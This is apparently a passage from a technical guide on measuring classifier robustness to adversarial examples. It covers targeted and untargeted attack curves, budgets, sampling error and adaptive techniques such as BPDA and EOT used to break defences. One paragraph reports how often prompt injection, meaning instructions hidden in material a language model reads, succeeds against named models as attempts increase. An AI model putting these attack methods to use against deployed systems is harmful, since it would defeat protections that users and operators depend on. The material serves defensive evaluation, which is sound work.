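Dong and colleagues draw one random target for each image, which takes little compute and works well for comparing models over many images. Averaging over all targets takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner report the average case, the easiest and the hardest, calling the last two the "best case" and "worst case" from the attacker's point of view. For ImageNet, they approximate the best and worst cases with 100 random targets per image.

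Targeting the easiest class gives the attacker the most freedom, and a perfect attack of this kind succeeds exactly when a perfect untargeted attack does. Targeting the least likely class takes only one run, but which class that is depends on the model. If two models give their lowest scores to different classes, the attacks on them have different targets, which makes the results harder to compare.

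Testing with a single target chosen for convenience can make a system look weaker or stronger than it is. In the example, the system would look defenceless if the tester always chose B and safe if the tester always chose E. Using the same class for every input, or the next class in the dataset's numbering, has the same problem. Some pairs of classes are much easier to confuse than others, so the measured rate describes only the pairs tested. A single target is appropriate only when the application itself determines it, as with the administrator, because an average over harmless targets would then hide the risk.

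Even random targets can make a model look more robust overall than it is when there are many classes. Suppose an attacker can make an ImageNet model predict only five of the 999 wrong classes for each image. A random target is one of those five about 0.5% of the time, so the target-class rate would be about 0.5%, even though an attacker who accepted any error would always succeed.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) compares two ImageNet models that other researchers had built, one with extra layers to remove noise. The model with the extra layers was stronger under attacks with random targets. When Gowal and colleagues aimed at the most likely wrong classes in turn and counted any error, the two models did about equally well. They suggest that the extra layers had reduced the number of wrong classes within reach. Both results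 can be right, because the first test measures how often an attack reaches a randomly chosen class and the second measures how often it causes any error.

### Targeted runs inside untargeted attacks

MultiTargeted, a method from Gowal and colleagues, uses targeted attacks to find untargeted errors. It addresses a flaw in the ordinary untargeted search, which moves toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if no perturbation within the budget can make the model predict that class.

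They illustrate the flaw with a single-number input and a three-class classifier. Raising the number brings the score for class 1 closer to the true class's score, but never past it within the budget. Lowering the number far enough makes the classifier choose class 2. A search that starts on the upper side moves to the top of the permitted range and stops there, where the input is still correctly classified. If random starting points are equally likely to fall on either side, two starts find the error 75% of the time. One run aimed at class 1 and another at class 2 always find it.

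For a linear classifier with a convex set of permitted inputs (one without dents or holes), they prove that one run per wrong class always finds the worst possible change. They also tested the ordinary search on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two starts, it succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs where an error was possible, and on 92.4% of those where only one wrong class was within reach. The second case matters more for good classifiers because they leave fewer wrong classes within reach.

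The proof does not cover deep networks in general, but MultiTargeted often works on them. With the same number of gradient computations, it lowered the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD, and the accuracy of another to 53.07%, compared with 53.70%. On a model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues explain that this model behaves less like a linear one near its inputs, so extra restarts help more than extra targets.

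AutoAttack relies heavily on targeted runs. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original input.
- FAB aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

An input counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks causes an error. Targeting also reduces FAB's computation, because each run considers only the true class and the target. The untargeted version needs gradients for every class at every step, which is impractical with a thousand classes.

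Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD on models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted version gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. For one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 35.9% under the targeted version and 48.4% under the untargeted one. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted version, which had nine runs to the untargeted version's five. Gowal and colleagues' results with equal computation suggest that the extra runs don't fully explain the difference.

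A newer test by Scionis and colleagues gave more mixed results. For each minimum-norm attack, their pool contains an untargeted run, five random restarts if the attack supports them, and runs against the nine most likely wrong classes. A selection procedure then allocates a limited number of queries to the runs that improve the result most. With 12,000 queries in total, targeted runs received 43% of them under ℓ0 and 39% under ℓ2, but less than 1% under ℓ∞ and none under ℓ1, where the procedure gave more queries to restarts. Targeted runs are therefore worth including in an untargeted evaluation, but how much they add depends on the norm and the other attacks used.

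A tester can't reuse these runs as a targeted curve, because Scionis and colleagues and AutoAttack both accept any misclassification. The objective also often differs from the one a targeted curve needs. MultiTargeted maximises the target's score minus the true class's score, and AutoAttack's version of Auto-PGD divides the same difference by a measure of the spread between the scores. Once the target's score is higher than the true class's, the classifier is wrong, but a third class may have the highest score. Melis and colleagues' gap suits a targeted curve because the target has to score higher than every other class.

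### What to hold equal

A comparison between two models should use the same inputs, norm, budgets and bounds on individual values. For the targeted curve, each input should also keep the same target at every budget and for every model. If the tester draws new targets for each budget, the curve can rise or fall because the targets changed.

The attacks being compared should also assume the same knowledge of the target system. Biggio and Roli distinguish an attacker who knows the whole system, one who knows its features and type of algorithm but has to train a substitute on similar data, and one who can only query it. A model under a white-box attack may look weaker than a model under a transfer attack because the white-box attacker knew more.

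Equal settings don't guarantee equally strong attacks. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study in which the most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious samples. The attack suited linear classifiers, but the researchers suspected that nonlinearity made the detector robust. They later showed with a gradient-based attack that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

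Researchers disagree on how much to adjust an attack to each model. Dong and colleagues use the same attack parameters for every model. Gowal and colleagues found that one common set of fixed parameters was not the best choice for any model they tested, and they tune the step size and objective for each. The second approach is fairer if every model gets the same amount of tuning, because the attacker's effort should be equal across models. For some defences, tuning parameters is not enough, and the attack must be designed specifically for the defence.

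The easiest way to compare computation is by the total number of gradient computations or queries per input, which is roughly iterations multiplied by restarts. How an attack divides that total between iterations and restarts also matters. Liu and colleagues ran their own attack once for 500 iterations and Auto-PGD ten times for 50 iterations each. The totals are equal, but Auto-PGD sets its step sizes based on run length, and Croce and Hein found that it reached better solutions in longer runs, so the short runs may have put it at a disadvantage.

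When both curves describe the same model, the untargeted attack may include nine targeted runs while the targeted attack has only one. Part of the distance between the curves then comes from the extra computation. Nine restarts towards the chosen class would give the targeted attack the same number of attempts.

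## Choosing attack strengths and computing the curves

Before running the attacks, the tester has to decide what the horizontal axis measures, how far it extends and how many points to compute. These choices affect how much computation is needed as well as the plot, because a strong attack on one image can take thousands of passes through the network.

### Norms, units and image size

The axis label should give the norm and the scale of the input values, for example "ℓ∞ budget, pixel values from 0 to 1". An ℓ∞ budget means the same thing for images of any size because it limits each value separately, but the meaning of an ℓ2 budget depends on the size of the image. If an attack changes each of d values by c, the ℓ2 size of the change is √(d × c²) = c√d. The table gives this size for a change of 0.01 to every value of a colour image.

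| Image size | Number of values (d) | ℓ2 size | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.0001 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3.88 | 0.0001 |
| 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 5.18 | 0.0001 |

The mean squared error is the sum of the squared changes divided by d, so it stays the same when only the image size changes. Dong and colleagues needed this because their ImageNet models take images of different sizes. They divide the ℓ2 size by √d, which gives the square root of the mean squared error. The square root is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the pixel values. One of their budgets is √0.001, or about 0.032, a typical change of about eight of the 255 brightness steps.

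The same conversion helps compare the usual ℓ2 budgets. ImageNet's budget of 3.0 is six times CIFAR-10's 0.5, but if the ImageNet images are 224 × 224, the typical change per value is 2.0 brightness steps for ImageNet and 2.3 for CIFAR-10. The conversion makes only the sizes of the changes comparable, and a model with larger inputs may still be easier or harder to fool at the same typical change.

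### Range and spacing

The axis should start at zero, to include the clean accuracy, and continue until the accuracy reaches zero. Carlini and colleagues ask for a range wide enough that the attack eventually succeeds on every input. Under ℓ∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the natural limit is 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

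People can no longer recognise many images well before that. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, although handwritten digits often stay legible at 0.3. The right-hand end of a curve may therefore describe attacks that nobody would call subtle. It is still worth computing because it helps to expose a failed attack and because the ranking of models can change there. Dong and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models trained on attacked images, called TRADES and PGD-AT. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. A plot that stopped at the usual 8/255, or 0.031, would not have shown this reversal.

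The target-class curve usually needs to extend to higher attack strengths than the accuracy curve, because accuracy can fall to zero while many inputs are not yet classified as the target class.

The points should be closest together where the curve is steepest. Under a perfect attack, accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so accuracy at any budget between two computed points must lie between their accuracies. Another point would add little if accuracy falls from 90% to 88% between them, but it would help if accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, because a straight line between those points could be far from the true curve.

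Scionis and colleagues used this idea to choose the ten budgets for their AutoAttack curve. They placed nine at percentiles of the distances that their other attacks had found for the same model. With evenly spaced percentiles, about the same number of inputs fail between each pair of neighbouring points. The tenth was the usual budget, which allows comparison with other papers. A tester who has no distances yet can test a coarse grid of budgets on a hundred inputs and add points where accuracy drops most.

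### Counting words, queries and attempts

For text and program files, the number of changes is often a more natural measure of attack strength than a norm on pixel values. Biggio and colleagues used such a count in their spam experiment. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues recommend choosing a count that reflects how much the changes interfere with the attacker's aims. A heavily altered spam email conveys its message less well, and a malicious PDF that has grown too large takes longer to send and so infects fewer computers.

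The chapter applies this to a detector that counts structural keywords in PDF files. Removing keywords risks corrupting the file, so the attack only adds them, and the horizontal axis shows the number added, from 0 to 50. The vertical axis shows the share of malicious files that the detector misses when its threshold is set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake. Fixing that percentage matters because any detector can catch more malware by blocking more files. The attack almost always got past the linear detectors after five to ten additions. A grid with steps of ten would have missed most of the rise in missed files, and since the number of additions is a whole number, there is no reason to skip any value in the steep part of the curve.

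Dong and colleagues also plot curves that keep the budget fixed and increase the attacker's computation, and they use the term "attack strength" only for this computation. On CIFAR-10 they fix the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 and plot accuracy against the number of iterations or, for attacks that can only query the model, the number of queries, up to 20,000. They argue that a model that takes 100 iterations to defeat is more resistant than one that takes ten, even if both end at zero accuracy.

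This argument is weak for white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. An iteration axis is more useful for checking that the attack has run long enough. The argument is stronger for queries, because the owner of an online service can count them and cut a user off.

Even so, a query curve describes only an attacker who has no better method. One defence that Dong and colleagues tested adds random noise inside the network. At 8/255, its accuracy was 79.7% against one query attack and 48.6% against another, but only 23.5% against a white-box attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that the random predictions spoil the attacker's gradient estimates.

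System cards, the safety reports that AI developers publish with their models, sometimes use the number of attempts as the attack strength for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A single success rate is thus one point on a curve and means little without the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others. The success rate also depends on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment,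 but when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A later VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 gives results for several attempt counts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives only a single score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

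### Rerunning a fixed-budget attack

The simplest way to compute a curve is to run the attack again at every budget. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* to find out whether larger networks are more robust. For each network, they measured the clean accuracy on 1,000 test images, then attacked the images at each budget and recorded the accuracy. They ran two attacks on each of 30 networks, which comprised ten sizes in each of three groups. They limited the test to 1,000 images because the computation an attack requires grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

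The tester can reduce the computation needed for the repeated runs by working upwards from the smallest budget. An altered input that succeeds at one budget is also allowed at every larger one, so the tester can keep it and attack only the remaining inputs. This also prevents accuracy from rising with the budget, which is convenient for the plot but hides such rises, which are one sign of a failed attack.

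SecML, a Python library that Gupta and colleagues used for one of their attacks, automates the repetition. The user gives the library's `CSecEval` tool an attack, the name of the setting to vary and a list of values. The tool attacks the test points at each value, and a plotting function then draws the curve. SecML's tutorial *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models* demonstrates this on a small artificial problem with three classes of points in a plane, where the classifier gets 99 of 100 test points right without an attack. The tutorial varies `dmax`, the maximum ℓ2 distance, from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

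The tutorial concludes that a perturbation as small as 0.1 can evade the classifier. But 0.1 is the smallest nonzero value on the list, so the curve cannot show whether a much smaller perturbation would also work. A second run from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01 would test this.

The attack is untargeted if `y_target` is `None` and targeted if `y_target` is the label of the class to aim for. The tutorial runs only the untargeted version. For a targeted curve, the tester also has to remove the points that belong to the target class and plot the target-class rate instead of the accuracy.

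The choice of search method can affect the amount of computation more than the number of budgets does. On one test point in the tutorial, ordinary PGD needed 39 gradient computations, while a version that sets each step length by line search needed six. Both changed the prediction to the same wrong class. A saving like that applies at every budget.

### Searching for each input's smallest budget

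A fixed-budget attack can also produce a distance for each input. Dong and colleagues do this with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which the smallest successful budget can lie:

1. Give inputs that the classifier already gets wrong a distance of zero for an untargeted curve. For a targeted curve, do so only if the classifier already outputs the target class.
2. Attack each remaining input at the largest budget on the axis. If the attack fails, record that the distance lies beyond the end of the axis.
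3. If it succeeds, try the budget halfway between the largest failure so far (zero at first) and the smallest success.
4. Repeat step 3 until the two are close enough, and record the smallest success as the distance.

Suppose the axis runs to 32/255 and the smallest change that fools the model on one image is 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, the attack succeeds at 32, 16 and 8, fails at 4, succeeds at 6 and fails at 5. These six runs show that the smallest change is between 5 and 6. Testing every whole step would take 32 runs.

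The method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget would also succeed at any larger one, which is true of a perfect attack but may not be true of a real one. If the attack on this image happened to fail at 16, the search would continue between 16 and 32 and record a distance more than three times too large. In a plain rerun, the same failure would affect only the point at 16.

### Counting minimum-norm distances

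After a single run of a minimum-norm attack, the tester sorts the distances and counts how many exceed each budget. Scionis and colleagues write the untargeted curve as

accuracy(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ > ε].

Here N is the number of inputs, and dᵢ is the smallest change found that makes the classifier wrong on input i, with dᵢ = 0 if it was already wrong. The term 1[dᵢ > ε] equals 1 if the distance exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The targeted curve counts the opposite case:

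target-class rate(ε) = (1/M) Σ 1[tᵢ ≤ ε],

where M is the number of eligible inputs and tᵢ is the smallest change found that makes the classifier output the target class.

The following table compares the number of queries needed to compute a curve with ten evenly spaced budgets above zero on 1,000 inputs, assuming one run of any attack takes 1,000 queries per input.

| Procedure | Runs per input | Total queries |
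|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget attack at every budget | 10 | 10 million |
| Binary search over the same budgets | up to 5 | up to 5 million |
| Minimum-norm attack | 1 | 1 million |

The minimum-norm attack also gives the accuracy at every budget in between without more attack runs. A second curve always requires a second set of runs, and a strong evaluation combines several attacks. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, one run of 500 steps took 1,000 queries per input, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at the usual ℓ2 budget alone.

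Scionis and colleagues also built a version of Auto-PGD that searches for a budget and an attack together. It starts from an estimate of the distance to the nearest wrong class. When a step produces an error, it shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful change so far; otherwise, it enlarges it. These adjustments get smaller during the run. This resembles a binary search, except that the attack continues from its current point instead of restarting at each budget.

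Because the distances are recorded every ten queries, a tester can also use a single run to plot a curve against computation, like Dong and colleagues' second kind. The tester picks a distance budget and counts how many inputs were within it after 100 queries, after 200, and so on.

### A worked example with ten inputs

Suppose a tester has run an untargeted and a targeted minimum-norm attack on ten inputs, none of which belongs to the target class. The distances are in arbitrary units.

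| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted distance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Targeted distance | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

The classifier already gets input 1 wrong, but the input must change by 3 before the classifier outputs the target class. For input 4 the two distances are equal, so no other wrong class is easier to reach than the target. The targeted distance is never smaller than the untargeted one for the same input, because reaching the target is itself an error.

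At a budget of 2, five untargeted distances (0, 1, 1, 2 and 2) are within the budget, so five inputs are still correct. The targeted distances of inputs 2 and 4 are also within it. The other budgets work the same way.

| Budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted distances within the budget | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Targeted distances within the budget | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
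| Target-class rate | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The accuracy curve could end at a budget of 6, but the target-class rate reaches 100% only at 9. Both curves are step functions that change only at the distances in the first table. For instance, accuracy is still 50% at a budget of 2.9, while a straight line between the points at 2 and 4 would give 36.5%.

The formula counts a distance equal to the budget as a success. If the tester counted only smaller distances, accuracy at a budget of 2 would be 70% instead of 50%. Exact ties are rare for norms that can take any value, but common when the budget is a number of words or pixels.

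The distances can also be summarized in one number. Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance for attacks with no limit on the change, since their success rate should always be 100%. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. In the example, it is 2.5 for the untargeted attack and 4.5 for the targeted one. Dong and colleagues' results show the same connection in real data. Under one white-box attack, PGD-AT had a median distance of 0.030, just below 8/255 (about 0.031), and its accuracy at 8/255 was 48.3%.

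### What minimum-norm distances hide

The two curves in the example come from different attacks, so subtracting both values from 100% does not give the share of inputs assigned to other wrong classes. At a budget of 4, accuracy is 20% and the target-class rate is 50%, but the remaining 30% does not measure an outcome of either attack. To calculate that share for the targeted attack, the tester needs to know what the classifier outputs when the attack fails.

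If the smallest successful change found by a minimum-norm attack exceeds the budget, there is no altered input to classify at that budget. Dong and colleagues score the original input instead, a rule they give in a footnote. Every input is then either classified as the target or keeps the prediction it had without an attack, so a targeted attack scored this way cannot cause a new error in a third class, whatever the model.

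A fixed-budget attack always returns an altered input, which may be misclassified without reaching the target class. At a budget of 4 in the example, this can happen to inputs 5, 7 and 8. Their untargeted distances are 2, 3 and 4, so an error is possible, but their targeted distances are 5, 6 and 7. A targeted fixed-budget attack might cause errors on all three or none of them. The following table compares the two rules, assuming that the attack reaches the target whenever it can and that input 1 stays misclassified when it cannot.

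| Budget | Target class | Correct, if the original input is kept | Other wrong class, if the original input is kept | Correct, with a fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 50–70% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 20–50% |
| 6 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0–20% |

The target-class rate is the same under both rules, so minimum-norm distances are enough to compute that curve, but not accuracy under the targeted attack or the target share of errors. At a budget of 4, keeping the original inputs makes the target share 100%, while a fixed-budget attack could make it as low as 5/8, or 63%.

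Which rule is more realistic depends on the attacker. Someone who can test an altered file in private will not send it if it misses the target, so the original input is a fair substitute. If the attacker has to walk up to a camera in printed glasses, they will be misidentified as a third person when the attack fails, so the tester should run a fixed-budget attack at a few of the budgets and record every predicted class.

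### Sampling error and separate targets

Each point on a curve is a percentage measured on a limited sample of inputs, so another sample would give a slightly different value. For a measured share p and N inputs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). At 50%, this is about ±10 percentage points with 100 inputs, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. Gupta et al. and Scionis et al. use 1,000 inputs per model. Dong et al. use 1,000 for ImageNet and all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10.

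The margin is narrower near the ends of the curve, at about ±1.4 points for a share of 5% with 1,000 inputs. At exactly 0%, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is misleading because the true accuracy could still be about 0.3% if none of 1,000 inputs survives an attack.

The tester uses the same inputs at every budget, so a sample that happens to contain many easy images raises neighbouring points on the curve together. The curve can therefore be smooth even when the sampling error is large.

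Error bars in published curves may show something other than a 95% margin. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues split their 1,000 files into training and test halves in five random ways and averaged the results. Their bars extend half a standard deviation to each side of the average. If the results follow a normal distribution, these bars cover only about 38% of the results and are much narrower than a 95% margin would be.

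For targeted attacks, an average over targets can hide large differences between them. Suppose that, in a ten-class problem, attacks at one budget succeed 80% of the time towards one class and 5% towards each of the other nine. The average target-class rate is 12.5%, which doesn't match the rate for any class. Melis and colleagues average their targeted results over several targets, as many papers do. Plotting a thin line for each target behind the average would show whether the average is representative.

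Separate curves for each target class need more data. If the tester draws one random target per image, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images provide only about 100 per target, and the margin of error at 50% grows to about ±10 points. Dong and colleagues' 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would provide about 1,000 per target, enough for a margin of ±3 points. Their 1,000 ImageNet images would provide only about one per target, so a tester who wants separate curves for ImageNet has to pick a few important targets in advance and attack every eligible image towards each.

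## Checking whether a curve reflects the model or a weak attack

A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that input, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered input and see the wrong answer. A failed attack doesn't prove that the input is safe, because the search may have missed a change within the budget that fools the classifier. Measured accuracy counts every failed attack as a correct classification, so it is an upper bound on the accuracy under a perfect attack. The target-class rate counts only successful attacks, so it is a lower bound on the rate an attacker could achieve.

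In the example with 1,000 inputs, accuracy was 40% and the target-class rate was 45%. On those inputs and at that budget, a perfect untargeted attack would leave at most 40% correct and perhaps none, while a perfect targeted attack would send at least 45% to the target class and perhaps all of them. Overstating accuracy and understating the target-class rate both make the model look safer than it is. A stronger attack can add errors inside or outside the target class, so the target share of errors (75% here) is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

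Comparing two models is riskier than judging one, because the difference between two upper bounds on robust accuracy does not bound the true difference. If one attack leaves model A with 50% accuracy and model B with 40%, A may be more robust, or the attack may be better suited to B.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on accuracy. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where available, but most methods work only on networks designed for them, and each proof covers only the inputs tested. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) list proven and measured accuracies in one table. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on ImageNet, an existing method has a proven accuracy of 45%, while their own defence has a measured accuracy of 55.34%. They warn that the two numbers are not equivalent guarantees. The true accuracy could be above 55% for the existing method and below 45% for their defence.

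### Five checks

Most testers have no proof, so they must look for signs that the attack was weak. The following checks come from a longer list by Carlini and colleagues, who included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in at least one published evaluation.

| Check | Reason | How failure looks on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches zero at large budgets | With no limit, the attacker can swap the input for one from another class | Accuracy levels off above zero, or the target-class rate below 100% |
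| Accuracy never rises with the budget | Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one | A bump or an upward slope |
| More iterations or restarts change little | A search that is still improving has not found its best result | The curve drops when the tester doubles the computation |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as transfer attacks | A white-box attacker could run the transfer attack too | The accuracy curve for the transfer attack lies below the white-box curve |
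| The attack takes the defence into account | Researchers tuned the standard attacks on other models | Often nothing visible, except that accuracy falls slowly |

Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and some useless defences probably pass all of it.

To check a curve at large budgets, a tester can work out an upper limit on the perturbation needed for an error without running any attack. For an untargeted curve, this limit is the distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. In MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with another label is less than 9, so Carlini and colleagues rule out any claim that the median perturbation needed is higher. For a targeted curve, the limit is the distance to the nearest image that the classifier assigns to the target class. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial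 Examples* argues that an evaluation should show where a defence breaks instead of listing attacks that it withstands. On this view, a defence is good enough if breaking it takes a change so large that it may alter what the image shows.

A rise in accuracy as the budget grows can reveal a weak attack, but only if the tester ran the attack separately at each fixed budget and did not carry results over from one budget to the next. A curve computed from minimum-norm distances can never rise, because the number of distances above the budget cannot increase as the budget grows. Accuracy can also rise for a harmless reason if the system rejects suspicious inputs.

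The number of iterations needed depends on the attack. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they cite a case that needed a million. Attacks without gradients can take more than 100,000 queries. Doubling the iterations does not expose every failure. For example, a gradient-based search that starts where the gradient is zero never moves, however many iterations it runs.

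White-box and transfer attacks should be compared on each input, because a white-box attack can cause more errors on average and still miss some that a transfer attack finds. The same check applies to other pairs of attacks, since an attack with many steps should cause more errors than one with a single step, and a gradient attack should cause more than random noise. A targeted attack that causes more errors than the untargeted one also suggests that the untargeted attack is weak.

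When several attacks have run, the tester should count an input as correct only if none of them succeeded on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 inputs. Each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but if the two sets of 40 don't overlap, the model's true accuracy under attack is at most 20%.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the input changes that would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking. It produces a high, slowly falling curve under ordinary gradient attacks, but a different attack can lower the whole curve.

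A clear case is defensive distillation, an early defence that trains the network to give probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer can no longer calculate a usable gradient from them. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), Auto-PGD left such a model with 99% accuracy when it used cross-entropy, but 0% when it used an objective based on the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities.

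An adaptive attack is one that the tester changes to suit the defence. For example, a defence may compress each image as a JPEG, a step that has no useful gradient. The tester can compress the image as usual when computing the scores, but treat the compression as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

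Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven published defences on 100 test images each, at one budget per model.

| Defence | Main problem with the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | Noisy gradients | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Gradients that change at every prediction | 32% | 0% |
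| Ensemble diversity | Only ten iterations | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Very small gradients and too few iterations | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack prepared on the undefended network | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Too few iterations, and a search that got stuck in the rejection class | 75% | 3% |

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, in the last row, warned that attacks unaware of a defence give overly optimistic results, and it designed an attack to avoid the region where the system rejects inputs. A later team that included four of the same researchers showed that its accuracy figures were still far too high, so following good principles evidently does not guarantee a good attack. Pintor and colleagues also cite 13 defences that were published after Carlini and colleagues' guidelines and had flawed evaluations.

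Their answer was to automate part of the checking. They define six indicators, which a program can compute from the attack's own run:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- The objective varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 points within a tiny distance (0.001) of the input.
- The search found a successful change but returned an unsuccessful one.
- The objective was still improving in the last ten iterations, by at least 1% of its total range.
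- The attack fooled a substitute model but not the real one.
- An attack with no budget limit fails.

The third indicator exposed a bug in the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. These implementations returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had fooled the model.

The sixth check gave warnings for all six of the more recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with Auto-PGD. Even with no limit on the change, the attacks failed on between two and five of ten inputs for five of the models, and on all ten for the other. Pintor and colleagues therefore fairly call these evaluations unreliable, but an unreliable figure can still be close to the true one. One of the models, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had 64% or 65% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, depending on the attack. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured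 61.9% at the same budget for a model from the same group. If it is the same model, five years of stronger attacks have lowered its measured accuracy by only about two or three percentage points.

Even if none of the indicators gives a warning, a stronger attack might still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that the software has none.

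Two common tools now include simpler checks. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, flags an evaluation if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, yields lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this flag can miss flawed evaluations, because finding errors without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

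### A success rate that stays flat

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven untargeted attacks on seven networks using four medical image datasets. The average white-box success rate on the convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. They conclude that success is "decoupled" from the size of the change to the image.

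The curve supports this only for the range they tested. An attack with a budget of zero cannot cause errors, so the success rate due to the attack must rise somewhere between zero and 2/255. Undefended networks often fail at very small budgets, so all five points may lie on the plateau after that rise. A plateau would also explain why they found almost no correlation between success and the size of the change. Once success stops growing with the budget, most of its variation comes from differences between datasets and models.

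However, saturation does not explain why transfer attacks on the same networks also stayed flat, at 75.5% to 79.0%. These attacks usually gain a lot from a larger budget, so it would be odd for them to stop improving at 2/255 while the networks still classified more than a fifth of the inputs correctly.

Errors that existed before the attack would explain both curves. Curl and colleagues count every input misclassified after the attack, and they used networks trained on ImageNet with no further training on medical images. They report neither the clean accuracy nor a point at zero budget. One dataset has nine tissue types, and a classifier guessing at random among nine equally common types would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

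This seems the most likely explanation, and adding a point at zero would test it. If "success" is already close to 90% there, the curves mostly reflect networks that never learned the task. If it is close to zero, the attacks saturated early, and extra points at 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 would show the rise. Either way, the flat curve would not show that the size of a change doesn't matter.

### An attack that does not know about the defence

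Guesmi and Shafique's defence, DRIFT, puts four small trained filters in front of an unmodified network and picks one at random for each prediction. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so an attacker who combines them gets a confused signal.

In one of Guesmi and Shafique's tests, the attacker knows the network but not the filters. Accuracy on ImageNet falls slowly, from 76.13% at 2/255 to 58.62% at 20/255. They say these results are an upper bound on robustness and can overestimate true security. The attack is in effect a transfer attack, since it searches for changes that fool the undefended network and then tries them on the defended one. The slow fall shows how well the defence resists an attacker who is unaware of it.

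The evaluation also included an attack that accounts for the filters and averages the gradient over several random draws at each step. The table shows the accuracy of the same type of network under each attack.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Unaware of the defence | Aware, 5 draws | Aware, 10 draws | Aware, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
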